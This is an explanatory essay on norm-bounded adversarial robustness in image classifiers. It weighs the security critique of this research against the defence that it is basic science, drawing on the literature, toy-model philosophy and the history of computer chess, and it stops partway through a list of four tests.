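# Norm-bounded adversarial robustness as basic science rather than security

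## Norm-bounded robustness and the case against it as security

Norm-bounded adversarial robustness is a property of machine-learning models that researchers study mainly in image classifiers. A classifier is robust in this sense on a given image if its answer stays correct however an adversary alters the pixels, as long as the change stays below a fixed mathematical size. Networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack this property. Someone who knows the network can usually find a change that a person would barely notice but that makes the network misclassify the image, for example as an ostrich. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on such attacks at more than 3,000.

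Many of those papers present the work as security research. Critics, including some in the field, reply that hardly any real attacker stays within a norm bound. Some researchers therefore defend the work as basic science, because it offers a simple setting in which to learn how neural networks generalize and what they represent. Whether that defence holds up depends on exactly what the restricted problem is and how much of the security case survives these criticisms.

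### Norms and the budget

An image classifier takes an image, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. If the classifier labels the original correctly but the sum incorrectly, the sum is an adversarial example.

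A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ. For example, δ might change the pixels of a four-pixel image by +0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0.

- The L0 norm counts the changed values, so here it is 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone in the field calls it one.)
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

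An attacker can change a few pixels completely under an L0 limit, or every pixel slightly under an L-infinity limit.

The limit is called the budget, written ε (epsilon), and the set of all images within ε of the original is the norm ball. The most familiar budget is an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they use 4/255 for L-infinity. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different sets of images. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image about 1.74 in L2, more than three times the L2 budget.

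Researchers came to favour L-infinity partly for convenience. The 2014 paper that popularized it justified the choice on the grounds that digital devices round off small differences anyway, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls "reasonable but arbitrary". A better reason is that L-infinity helps keep labels correct. Scoring a classifier on an altered image requires the right answer, and researchers reuse the original image's label so that no human has to look again. This label propagation works only if the norm ball contains no images of other classes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, checked this condition on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In L0 and L2, some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. One 7 and one 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2, but at some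 pixel they differed by 0.996, nearly the whole range, so no reasonable L-infinity budget would reach from one to the other.

Authors often describe perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, which is a slight overstatement. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports their size on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where lower means more alike. The attacked images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw face photographs beside altered copies and had to say which was altered, or that the two were the same. At 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time, compared with about a third for blind guessing, though they were looking for a difference. Larger budgets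 leave more visible traces. In *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS distance rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.40 at 32/255, and the paper declines to call any of the perturbations imperceptible.

### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem. Let f be the classifier, x the image, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for

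max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts at a random point in the norm ball and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a short step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the ball if it falls outside. After tens or hundreds of repetitions, the network usually assigns the image to a different class. PGD assumes a white-box attacker, one who can read the network's weights.

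Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst perturbation in the norm ball. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size (the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer), so researchers report accuracy against the best attack they have. This figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues describe a published defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.5% under their standard set of four attacks and to 7.4% under a simple extra attack. In their 2021 snapshot, the best CIFAR-10 model had a standard accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 66.6% at 8/255.

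The most durable way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, the trainer seeks network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in the norm ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack, in which PGD finds a perturbation of each training image that raises the current network's loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and the cycle repeats with a new attack on the updated network. With k attack steps per image, training takes roughly k times as long as usual. Another drawback is that every highly robust model that Croce and colleagues examined at 8/255 had noticeably lower standard accuracy than an ordinary model.

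### Two origins

The phenomenon entered the literature twice in 2013, through work with different aims. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to know whether trained networks are smooth, meaning that an image very near a correctly labelled one gets the same label. They looked for the smallest L2 change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and on every network they studied they found a tiny one for every image they tried. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly under deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial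 examples" for these images to describe what they called "intrinsic blind spots" in what networks learn, without having an adversary in mind.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) came from computer security, and its adversary was a real type of attacker, someone trying to get a malicious PDF file past a detector. Its optimization problem is almost the same as the one above. The attacker lowers the detector's suspicion score while staying within some maximum distance of the original file. Here the distance stands for the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense, and it depends on the application. In the PDF case, removing content was not feasible, so the attacker could only add it. Later work on images kept the formula but mostly let the distance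 stand for what a person can see, which played no part in the original paper.

### The security critique

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which attackers this later work protects against. One of the colleagues was Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored the Szegedy paper and helped develop adversarial training. They criticised only papers that propose defences against small perturbations and justify them as security. They found well over fifty such papers that use what they call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the classifier errs. In a footnote, Goodfellow calls some of the work with other motives a useful form of basic research.

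A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues built theirs from cases, asking what the attacker must preserve in each. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate heavy cropping. Someone on a banned list who wants to get past face-recognition cameras and human guards has to look like a person with an uncovered face, but it can be any person. A spammer has to keep the advertisement but can create everything around it from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service whose attacker needed a change that people cannot distinguish from the original. Stealth often helps, since it gives the attacker deniability or more time before someone notices, but an attacker who can't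 make an imperceptible change can make a slightly visible one or start from a different image.

This argument rests on a failure to find examples, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their own cases as sketches. Its force comes from placing the burden of proof on those who present a defence as security. If the defence reduces accuracy, they should identify at least one system whose attackers it would stop. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system.

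They then went through the scenarios that defence papers do mention, and in each one the restricted perturbation is among the harder ways for an attacker to get what they want. The most common scenario is a stop sign with a subtle pattern on it that makes self-driving cars misread it. Making the pattern takes expertise, and it may fail under different light, from another angle or on a network other than the one the attacker studied. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in high winds, so the designers of self-driving cars already have to handle missing signs, however their classifier treats altered ones. A driver who wants to beat traffic cameras can buy a clear spray that overexposes the number plate in photographs. The spray works on human reviewers too, whereas a plate that the software misreads is only passed to a human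 reviewer. Malware authors can rewrite their code at will, so they have no reason to stay close to some randomly chosen earlier virus.

Even if an attacker did have to escape human notice, the norm ball would still be the wrong set of allowed changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice. Shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Two pixels have changed by the full range, so the L-infinity distance is 1, about thirty times a budget of 8/255. An attacker limited only by human eyesight could use that shift and many other changes far outside the ball. How visible a change is also depends on how long observers look and how much they care, and no norm on pixels can account for either.

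Images that are close in a norm can also look different to people. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ran online studies with 299 participants, using pairs of CIFAR-10 and MNIST images that were closer together than the thresholds in common use. People frequently took some of these pairs for different objects or different digits. Closeness in a norm is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for looking alike. The insufficiency is the bigger problem for work inside the norm ball, because it means that label propagation can give the classifier wrong labels. The result establishes that such images exist within the usual budgets, but not how often an ordinary attack produces one.

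Few people in the field now dispute the general point. Muthukumar (2025) calls it widely recognized in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) add that researchers often choose the budget arbitrarily and then justify it by looking at a few examples.

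### The test set attack and a dissent

The strongest argument in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues is an attack that involves no perturbation. The standard rules give the attacker a random image, and classifiers get some random images wrong. In what the paper calls the test set attack, the attacker submits the image unchanged and hopes it is one of these. Every defence in the survey was vulnerable because every one made some errors on ordinary test images. As a hypothetical example, if an ordinary classifier has a standard accuracy of 95% and an adversarially trained one has 87%, an attacker submitting unmodified images would need about 20 tries on average to get a mistake from the first and about 8 from the second. The defence makes this attack easier, and many published defences do lower standard accuracy.

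People do behave this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, had posted on Twitter to show it failing. Some showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Others were plain photographs of a granola bar or a traffic cone. The users had no access to the network and presumably no special expertise. They tried things until something worked.

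The paper concludes from this that anything that worsens test error should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed and explains why in a subsection under his name. A standard test set is drawn independently from the same source as the training data, but a deployed system may face very different data. Measuring the fraction of possible images that a classifier gets wrong is also of limited use, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by many models. Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The resulting images occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, yet for most undefended models an attacker can count on finding an error among them. So a mistake that anyone can produce on demand should be weighted differently from a rare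 accidental one.

Goodfellow would set those weights by estimating the conditions of use. Assuming there will be no attacks is usually too optimistic, and assuming every input is an attack is too pessimistic.

### When a robust model pays

Say that a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker who obeys the norm bound, while the rest are ordinary images. A model with standard accuracy s and robust accuracy r then answers (1 − p)·s + p·r of them correctly. Write "loss" for the standard accuracy that the robust model gives up and "gain" for the robust accuracy it adds. The robust model comes out ahead when p × gain exceeds (1 − p) × loss, which rearranges to

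p > loss / (loss + gain).

Suppose the ordinary classifier in the invented example has a robust accuracy of 0% and the robust one 50%. The robust model then loses 8 points on clean inputs and gains 50 on attacked ones, so the two models break even when 8/58, or about 14%, of inputs come from an attacker. If the share is 10%, the ordinary model gets 85.5% right overall and the robust one 83.3%. If it is 20%, the robust model does better, with 79.6% against 76%.

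Gilmer and colleagues make the same comparison for real models, using results from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training whenever the network's raw scores for an image and its attacked version differ. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, Kannan and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 27.9%, against 0.7% for an ordinarily trained network. Standard accuracy fell slightly, to 72%. The two models break even when 7.1% of inputs are attacks, which, given the 27.2-point gain in robust accuracy, corresponds to a loss of about two points of standard accuracy. Adversarial training without the penalty reached a robust accuracy of only 3.9%, too low for it to be the best of the three models at any share of attacks.

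The modest-looking requirement of 7.1% depends heavily on the gain being real. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the model that Kannan and colleagues had released, whereas the original evaluation had stopped at ten. Robust accuracy fell to 0.6%, about the same as for an undefended network. With no gain, the formula returns 100%, meaning that the robust model would not be worth having even if every input were an attack. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published numbers came from other models, which they had not released. It is therefore safer to treat the 7.1% as an illustration of the method than as a fact about any defence.

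The formula also assumes that the attacker stays inside the norm ball. An attacker who submits unmodified images, or alters them in ways the training didn't cover, may benefit from the loss without being affected by the gain. Anyone who uses the break-even share to justify a defence has to estimate how many attackers will keep to the bound, and Gilmer and colleagues found little support for assuming that attackers do.

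### Images that arrive as files

The best reply on security grounds is that the norm bound can be realistic where an attacker submits an image directly in digital form. Croce and colleagues make this point while accepting that norm-bounded robustness has limits, and they cite attacks on ad blockers and on copyright detection. Detectors of AI-generated pictures, the subject of *RAID*, are another natural case. No camera, printer or weather comes between the attacker and the pixels, so a change of a few steps in each colour value can reach the classifier intact. Croce and colleagues also describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. This is fair, because an attacker who can change an image in any way can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails inside the norm ball also fails against that attacker.

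The reply shows that some attackers could use a norm-bounded perturbation, but not that they would have to. Anyone uploading a file, including the pirate with the boxing match, can crop it, add a border or pick a different file. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that attacks in the wild are usually much more involved, and that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use. When Kannan and colleagues presented their own defence, they called the norm bound "a simplified task" and said they chose it because it lends itself to benchmarks.

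## The basic-science defence and the tests it must pass

An unrealistic task can still be worth studying if researchers can learn something from it more easily than from realistic tasks. Some researchers defend norm-bounded robustness on these grounds. Some versions of this basic-science defence also keep a claim about security.

### A way to label more images

Goodfellow gave an early and detailed version of the basic-science defence in a 2018 lecture. He called the norm ball a toy game and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly used in early genetics experiments. He thought the game had no bearing on most practical problems but suited basic research because it is clear and difficult.

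His rationale starts with the shortage of labels. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives an answer for any image of the right size, but the test set has correct labels for only 10,000, and an attacker can choose any other image. Label propagation extends the test to some of these by copying each test image's label to nearby images. The norm ball marks how far from the test image the label can safely be copied.

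If that is the ball's purpose, the budget should be as large as the labels allow, so that the test covers as many images as possible. Two images of different classes have to be more than 2ε apart, or their balls will overlap and some image will receive both labels. In the MNIST comparison by Goodfellow, which left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, the closest pair of different digits in L-infinity was a 4 and a 9, which differed by 0.76 at most. Balls of any radius below 0.38 therefore stay apart, and the leading MNIST defence of the time used 0.3. Random noise of that size is plainly visible. (Keeping the balls apart is a minimum condition. An image can stop looking like its class without entering another ball, as the human studies by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter suggest.)

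On this account, perturbations need not be imperceptible. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations too small to see. He would rather test a classifier on every possible image, but no one can label them all. A new evaluation method would count as progress if it labelled more images or came closer to a real threat, and a better model of human vision would matter only if it helped with one of those goals. This answers one part of the security critique, the complaint that norms are a poor measure of what people notice.

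The difficulty of the game depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Goodfellow thought this version was little more interesting than ordinary training on altered images. Defenders have found it extremely hard to win when they must commit to a network first, because the attacker can then study it and adapt.

Goodfellow expected the lessons to extend beyond attacks. Adversarial training had once improved accuracy on ordinary images, and a related method had come first in a recent benchmark of learning from partly labelled data. He also compared image classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Adversarial examples can reveal that a network, like the horse, gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

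He is more guarded in his footnote in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. He writes that work on small perturbations is useful basic research if it illuminates the techniques, shortcomings or advances of deep networks, and that it may later have implications for security. A paper that reports only a higher robust accuracy doesn't obviously meet that condition.

### Motives without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues similarly proposed that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. They reasoned that an error an attacker finds by optimization is still an error, and worth removing if possible. On this view, errors inside the norm ball have to be weighed against all the others that a classifier makes. Many existing defences remove some of these errors but add mistakes on ordinary photographs, so they are not clearly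 improvements.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists three reasons to study them: security, worst-case testing and comparison with people. The last two apply even if no attacker exists.

The argument for worst-case testing is that it can find failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attack searches for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues argued that if a strong attacker cannot make the system misbehave, there is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. That is right for randomness within the set the attacker searched, but a search of the norm ball gives no assurance about a rotated camera or a wet lens, which change pixels by far more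 than the budget. A successful attack also doesn't imply that the failure will ever happen by accident, since the inputs that fool a network may be extremely rare among natural ones.

Classifiers rival humans on many standard image tests, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to chance. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that people and networks make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. They added that some adversarial examples also fool people who see them only briefly, so the size of the gap between people and networks depends partly on how experimenters test the people.

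This motive makes human perception relevant again, because measuring the gap between classifiers and people requires knowing how people respond to the same images. Goodfellow instead measured classifiers against correct answers, which human judgement can only approximate. The two purposes may call for different perturbation budgets, so readers cannot judge a paper's choice of ε unless the paper states its purpose.

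Carlini and colleagues argue that even research unrelated to security needs a threat model, because a scientific claim must be open to refutation. The claim that a network is robust is either impossible to test or trivially false, depending on what the attacker may do. One good attack can refute the more specific claim that the network keeps 60% accuracy under any L-infinity change of up to 8/255.

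### Failure in the ball and failure elsewhere

Carlini and colleagues also made a claim about security. They conceded that norm-bounded robustness does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, but wrote that a lack of it will "almost certainly" imply a lack of robustness to those threats too. They concluded that working on the bounded problem is a useful exercise.

The implication holds for an attacker who uploads files and knows the network, because they can make any change in the norm ball. It may not hold for attackers with less control or knowledge. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't control each pixel the camera records, and the PDF attacker of Biggio and colleagues could add content but not remove it. An attacker who can only submit images and read the answers may never find the point in the ball that the network misclassifies. In these cases "almost certainly" is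 an expectation about how trained networks behave, which only experiments can check.

If every classifier that withstands realistic attacks also withstands norm-bounded ones, then norm-bounded robustness is necessary for robustness to realistic attacks. But it does not follow that researchers should work on it first, or that a method for achieving it is a step towards robustness to realistic attacks. Methods that work against norm-bounded attacks might be useless against others, and a quite different method might solve both problems at once.

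### Conceptual soundness

A more ambitious version came from researchers who work on certification, which means proving that no perturbation within the budget changes a classifier's answer. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) noted that practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and have not widely adopted certified defences. They therefore asked again why anyone should care.

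Part of Mangal and colleagues' answer is conceptual soundness, the tendency of a model to rely on high-level features that people would accept as good reasons for its answers. One of their two imagined classifiers labels a photograph of a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls may well appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would tell cats from dogs that way, so the classifier is unsound even if it is usually right. They argue that adversarial examples always reveal such a fault. The perturbation is meaningless by construction but changes the answer, so the network must be relying on something that isn't a sound reason.

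The argument makes robustness necessary for soundness but not sufficient. A tennis ball is a large object, and an attacker limited to 8/255 may be unable to erase it or draw one in. A classifier that relies on tennis balls could therefore be robust throughout the norm ball and as unsound as before. The argument also relies heavily on the claim that the perturbation is "meaningless by construction". The perturbation means nothing to a person, but it may still be evidence about the label. That is an empirical question about the data, and experiments on non-robust features address it directly.

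Mangal and colleagues also call norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical, and the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness. The bedrock claim is partly mathematical. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees moves it far outside any small norm ball around the original, but the angle is a single number, and "at most ten degrees either way" is itself a ball in the space of angles. Researchers can therefore adapt certification methods from pixels to rotations by bounding the angle. The proof technique carries over in this example, but training a network on pixel perturbations does not make it robust to rotation.

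Defenders of norm-bounded research give a good reason for not replacing norms with something closer to human judgement. A norm is crude, but it supports a guarantee, and nobody can write down a formula for "means the same to a person". A researcher could train a second network to measure whether two images are alike, but an attacker might then fool both networks together, and any proof that relied on the second network would be worthless.

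Mangal and colleagues' last argument is that norm-bounded robustness has benefits unrelated to attacks. They credit it with, among other things, better performance under distribution shift (when data differ from the training data), better results when a trained network is reused for a new task, and predictions that are easier to interpret.

The security part of the case is weaker than it looks. To show that a lack of robustness is dangerous, Mangal and colleagues cite eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign. These conspicuous physical objects illustrate the danger of adversarial examples in general, which security critics never denied, but they give little support for studying norm-bounded perturbations.

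### Claims that need different evidence

The versions of this defence conflate at least three claims: that norm-bounded robustness is necessary for security, that studying it is informative about how networks learn, and that robust models have useful by-products, whatever the reason. A researcher can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

The security claim could be tested by subjecting many models to both norm-bounded and realistic attacks. If some models withstood the realistic attacks but failed against the norm-bounded ones, that would count heavily against the claim. The learning claim depends on whether the work has produced explanations of how networks generalize or what they represent, and whether those explanations survive further tests. Testing the by-products requires comparing robust and ordinary models on some other task, with everything else held equal, though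 a robust model could do better without anyone knowing why.

A result's practical value can differ greatly from its scientific value. Suppose someone reached 95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 through adversarial training with a hundred times more data. This might matter to a company that filters uploaded images, but it would teach very little about learning beyond the fact that more data helps. Failed defences, however, can be instructive. Goodfellow counted many of them as useful contributions because they led researchers to the stronger attacks that exposed them.

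In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, the slides of a 2021 talk, Carlini writes that he does not care whether a defence is robust, only that "we learn something new". The basic-science defence appeals to the same standard, but Carlini's refrain in the talk is "Let's attack real systems", and he argues that this is where the new knowledge is. Someone attacking a deployed content filter faces an unknown network behind unknown image processing, with a limited number of tries. Each of these raises questions that the standard setting leaves out. So one can hold that learning is what counts and still conclude that studying norm-bounded attacks is no longer a good way to learn.

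Defenders also need to keep to one claim at a time. Someone who answers the security critique by saying the work is basic science, and then answers doubts about its scientific value by citing the threat from attackers, has supported neither claim.

### Motives in 2013 and 2014

The early papers are mostly evidence that the founders did not adopt the basic-science defence only after the criticism. If they had, it would deserve some suspicion, because almost any work can be called basic science once its practical purpose has failed. Gilmer and colleagues report that the research on small perturbations grew out of a surprising observation "with no security motivation attached", and Carlini describes the first papers in that research as wholly about generalization, with separate work on security running in parallel.

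Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know whether networks are smooth, but they also used the adversarial examples they discovered to train networks. On ordinary, unattacked test images, a small network for handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.6% with a standard training method and about 1.3% with a better one. When they kept adding new adversarial examples to the training data, the error rate fell below 1.2%.

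Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, were also after an explanation. Many people supposed that adversarial examples arose because deep networks are so convoluted. The paper argued that they arise because networks behave too much like linear functions, which simply multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. If the attacker shifts each of n values by ε, always in the direction of the weight's sign, the total changes by

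ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The change grows with the number of inputs while the largest single shift stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, it comes to about 96 times the average weight. If the signs of the shifts were random and the weights all of equal size, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the total would typically change by only ε × m × √n, or about 1.7 times the average weight. This would explain why networks that tolerate a good deal of random noise fail under much smaller deliberate changes.

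On the basic-science defence, this research should produce results like the linear account, whether or not that account is complete. The account explains a puzzling fact by a general property of the models, and others can test its consequences. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one themselves. If the direction of the perturbation is what matters, training on random noise of the same maximum size should give little protection. Networks trained on such noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, against 17.9% for an adversarially trained network. They also found that adversarial training reduced a large network's error rate on unmodified digits, from 1.14% after normal training to an average of 0.78%.

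The 2014 paper also mentions label propagation, but only in a remark. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way of asking for labels on new points, with the human labeller replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Their perturbation budget fits this idea better than it fits their argument from rounding. Image files lose only differences below 1/255, but on MNIST Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25, about 64 times as large. They justified this by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

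Gilmer and colleagues wrote in July 2018 that the norm ball in the 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would generalize to other problems. Goodfellow was an author of both papers, so this is first-hand testimony, but it came four years later. His lecture with the drosophila comparison is dated June 2018. The defence and the critique therefore appeared within weeks of each other and partly from the same person, so it would be wrong to treat the defence as an excuse prompted by the critique.

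None of this covers the literature that came in between. Gilmer and colleagues list nine follow-up papers with no security motive and well over fifty that presented defences as security. They were looking for defence papers, so their list is not a representative sample of the field. Still, defending dozens of these papers as basic science would give them a purpose they didn't originally have, and work designed to raise a robustness score may lack the experiments needed to answer a scientific question.

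### What a toy can teach

Scientists often study deliberately unrealistic problems, and philosophers have asked what these are good for. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines toy models as extremely simple and highly idealized, and proposes that their purpose is to give scientists understanding. How much understanding they give depends on whether they apply a well-confirmed theory. Some do so in simplified form, as when a physicist uses Newton's laws to describe a planet circling the sun and ignores all the other planets. These models can explain how something actually happens. Models that don't apply such a theory often explain only how it could happen.

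An example of the second sort is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Páez lists among the paradigm cases in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Imaginary households on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbours are like them. Even when each household would be content in a mixed area, the grid often ends up sharply divided. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but it can't show that they produced it in any particular city.

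A toy model can be useful without representing anything. *Talk about toy models* (Luczak, 2017) argues this with the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls that all move one place at each step and change colour when they cross certain marked points. If all the balls start white, the ring usually drifts towards an even mixture and appears to settle there. But after two circuits each ball has crossed every mark twice, and the ring is back to all white. No physical system works like this, but physicists use the ring to see how reversible rules can produce apparently irreversible behaviour.

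Norm-bounded research uses several kinds of toy model, which call for different standards. Theorists prove results about invented data, such as points on two spheres, and no well-confirmed theory of deep learning connects those results to photographs. On the view of Reutlinger and colleagues, such a theorem would show how vulnerability could arise, much as Schelling's model shows how segregation could. When a researcher attacks a network trained on CIFAR-10, however, the network and its failure are real, and only the attacker is idealized. The result is a fact about that network, but it is unclear how far it extends to other networks and other kinds of change.

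The comparison with fruit flies is closer to this experimental case. A fruit fly is a real animal, and biologists expect some of what they learn from it to hold for other animals because animals descend from common ancestors and share much of their machinery. Robustness researchers have a similar but weaker reason, which is that most neural networks consist of similar parts and learn by similar algorithms. This makes it plausible that a finding in the norm ball will carry over, but researchers still need to check whether it does.

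### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time at a physics institute on chess by calling the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces what followed. The reasons for choosing chess were much like those Goodfellow later gave for the norm ball. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, valued the game because its rules and goal were sharply defined and it was neither trivially simple nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily.

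The computer scientist John McCarthy, who took up Kronrod's phrase, gave the classic argument for working on such problems. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) imagined someone in 1910 telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to work on elephants because they are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have answered that flies produce a new generation in two weeks, fit in a bottle by the thousand, and cost little to feed. McCarthy also gave an example of impatience harming research. In 1971 the American defence research agency cancelled a robotics project because nobody could promise quick results, and moved the same people to another field. Eighteen years later researchers were still citing the group's papers from 1970 and 1971, but not those from 1973 to 1975.

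Yet McCarthy thought that chess had failed in the role. He said that the people who wrote chess programs were mostly sportsmen or businessmen, with little incentive to publish how their programs worked. He also gave an example of how a program could succeed without adding to anyone's understanding. In 1974 Hans Berliner had published a chess position meant to show that programs needed an overall strategy. A person can solve it with a simple plan. Black's king has to stay near a white pawn to stop it from becoming a queen, so White's king is free to walk around the other pawns and capture one from behind. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the computer chess championship to try the position on their programs. Every program solved it within twenty seconds by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so the position no longer tested for an overall strategy.

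After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, McCarthy made the complaint more sharply, in a passage Ensmenger quotes. He said computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger's explanation starts with how easy progress in chess was to measure and show off, because the game had numerical ratings, regular tournaments and a large store of recorded games. One method, a deep search through possible moves and replies, kept winning and improved as computers got faster. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead. The method was of little use for other problems, and it drew effort away from approaches that might have been more useful. Even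 the real fruit fly had a similar effect on genetics, where its success made the study of how traits pass between generations dominant while the study of how embryos develop was neglected.

Like the chess programs on Berliner's position, the defences that scored best on robust accuracy passed the test without having the broader ability it was supposed to indicate. Goodfellow in effect drew this parallel on a slide about the "disappointing outcome" of the toy game. He had hoped that some simple idea, perhaps a network that tracks its own uncertainty, would win inside the norm ball and also do well on images that nobody could label automatically. In practice, training directly on the measured quantity gave the best results, and the resulting defences did not generalize beyond the ball.

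Neither McCarthy nor Ensmenger concluded that toy problems are a mistake. McCarthy asked computer scientists for more of them, and recommended Go because he expected brute search to fail there. Ensmenger blames chess less than the narrow way one method came to define it. By the same reasoning, a poor record of defences would show that raising the score is a poor way to learn from the norm ball, without settling whether researchers can learn anything from it.

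### Four tests

This history suggests four tests for the evidence about norm-bounded robustness: tractability, novelty, reach and cost.

Tractability, the norm ball's main attraction, is whether researchers can settle questions inside the ball that they can't settle outside it. The norm ball is less tractable than chess, where a program wins or loses, because a measured robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to test it. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. Certification removes this doubt, but it can be slow and inconclusive. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that needed up to five minutes per image to reach a verdict on at most 80% of images, for a small network not trained with certification in mind. Theorems and controlled experiments may settle more than comparisons of defences do, because they can address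 questions that don't depend on finding the strongest attack.

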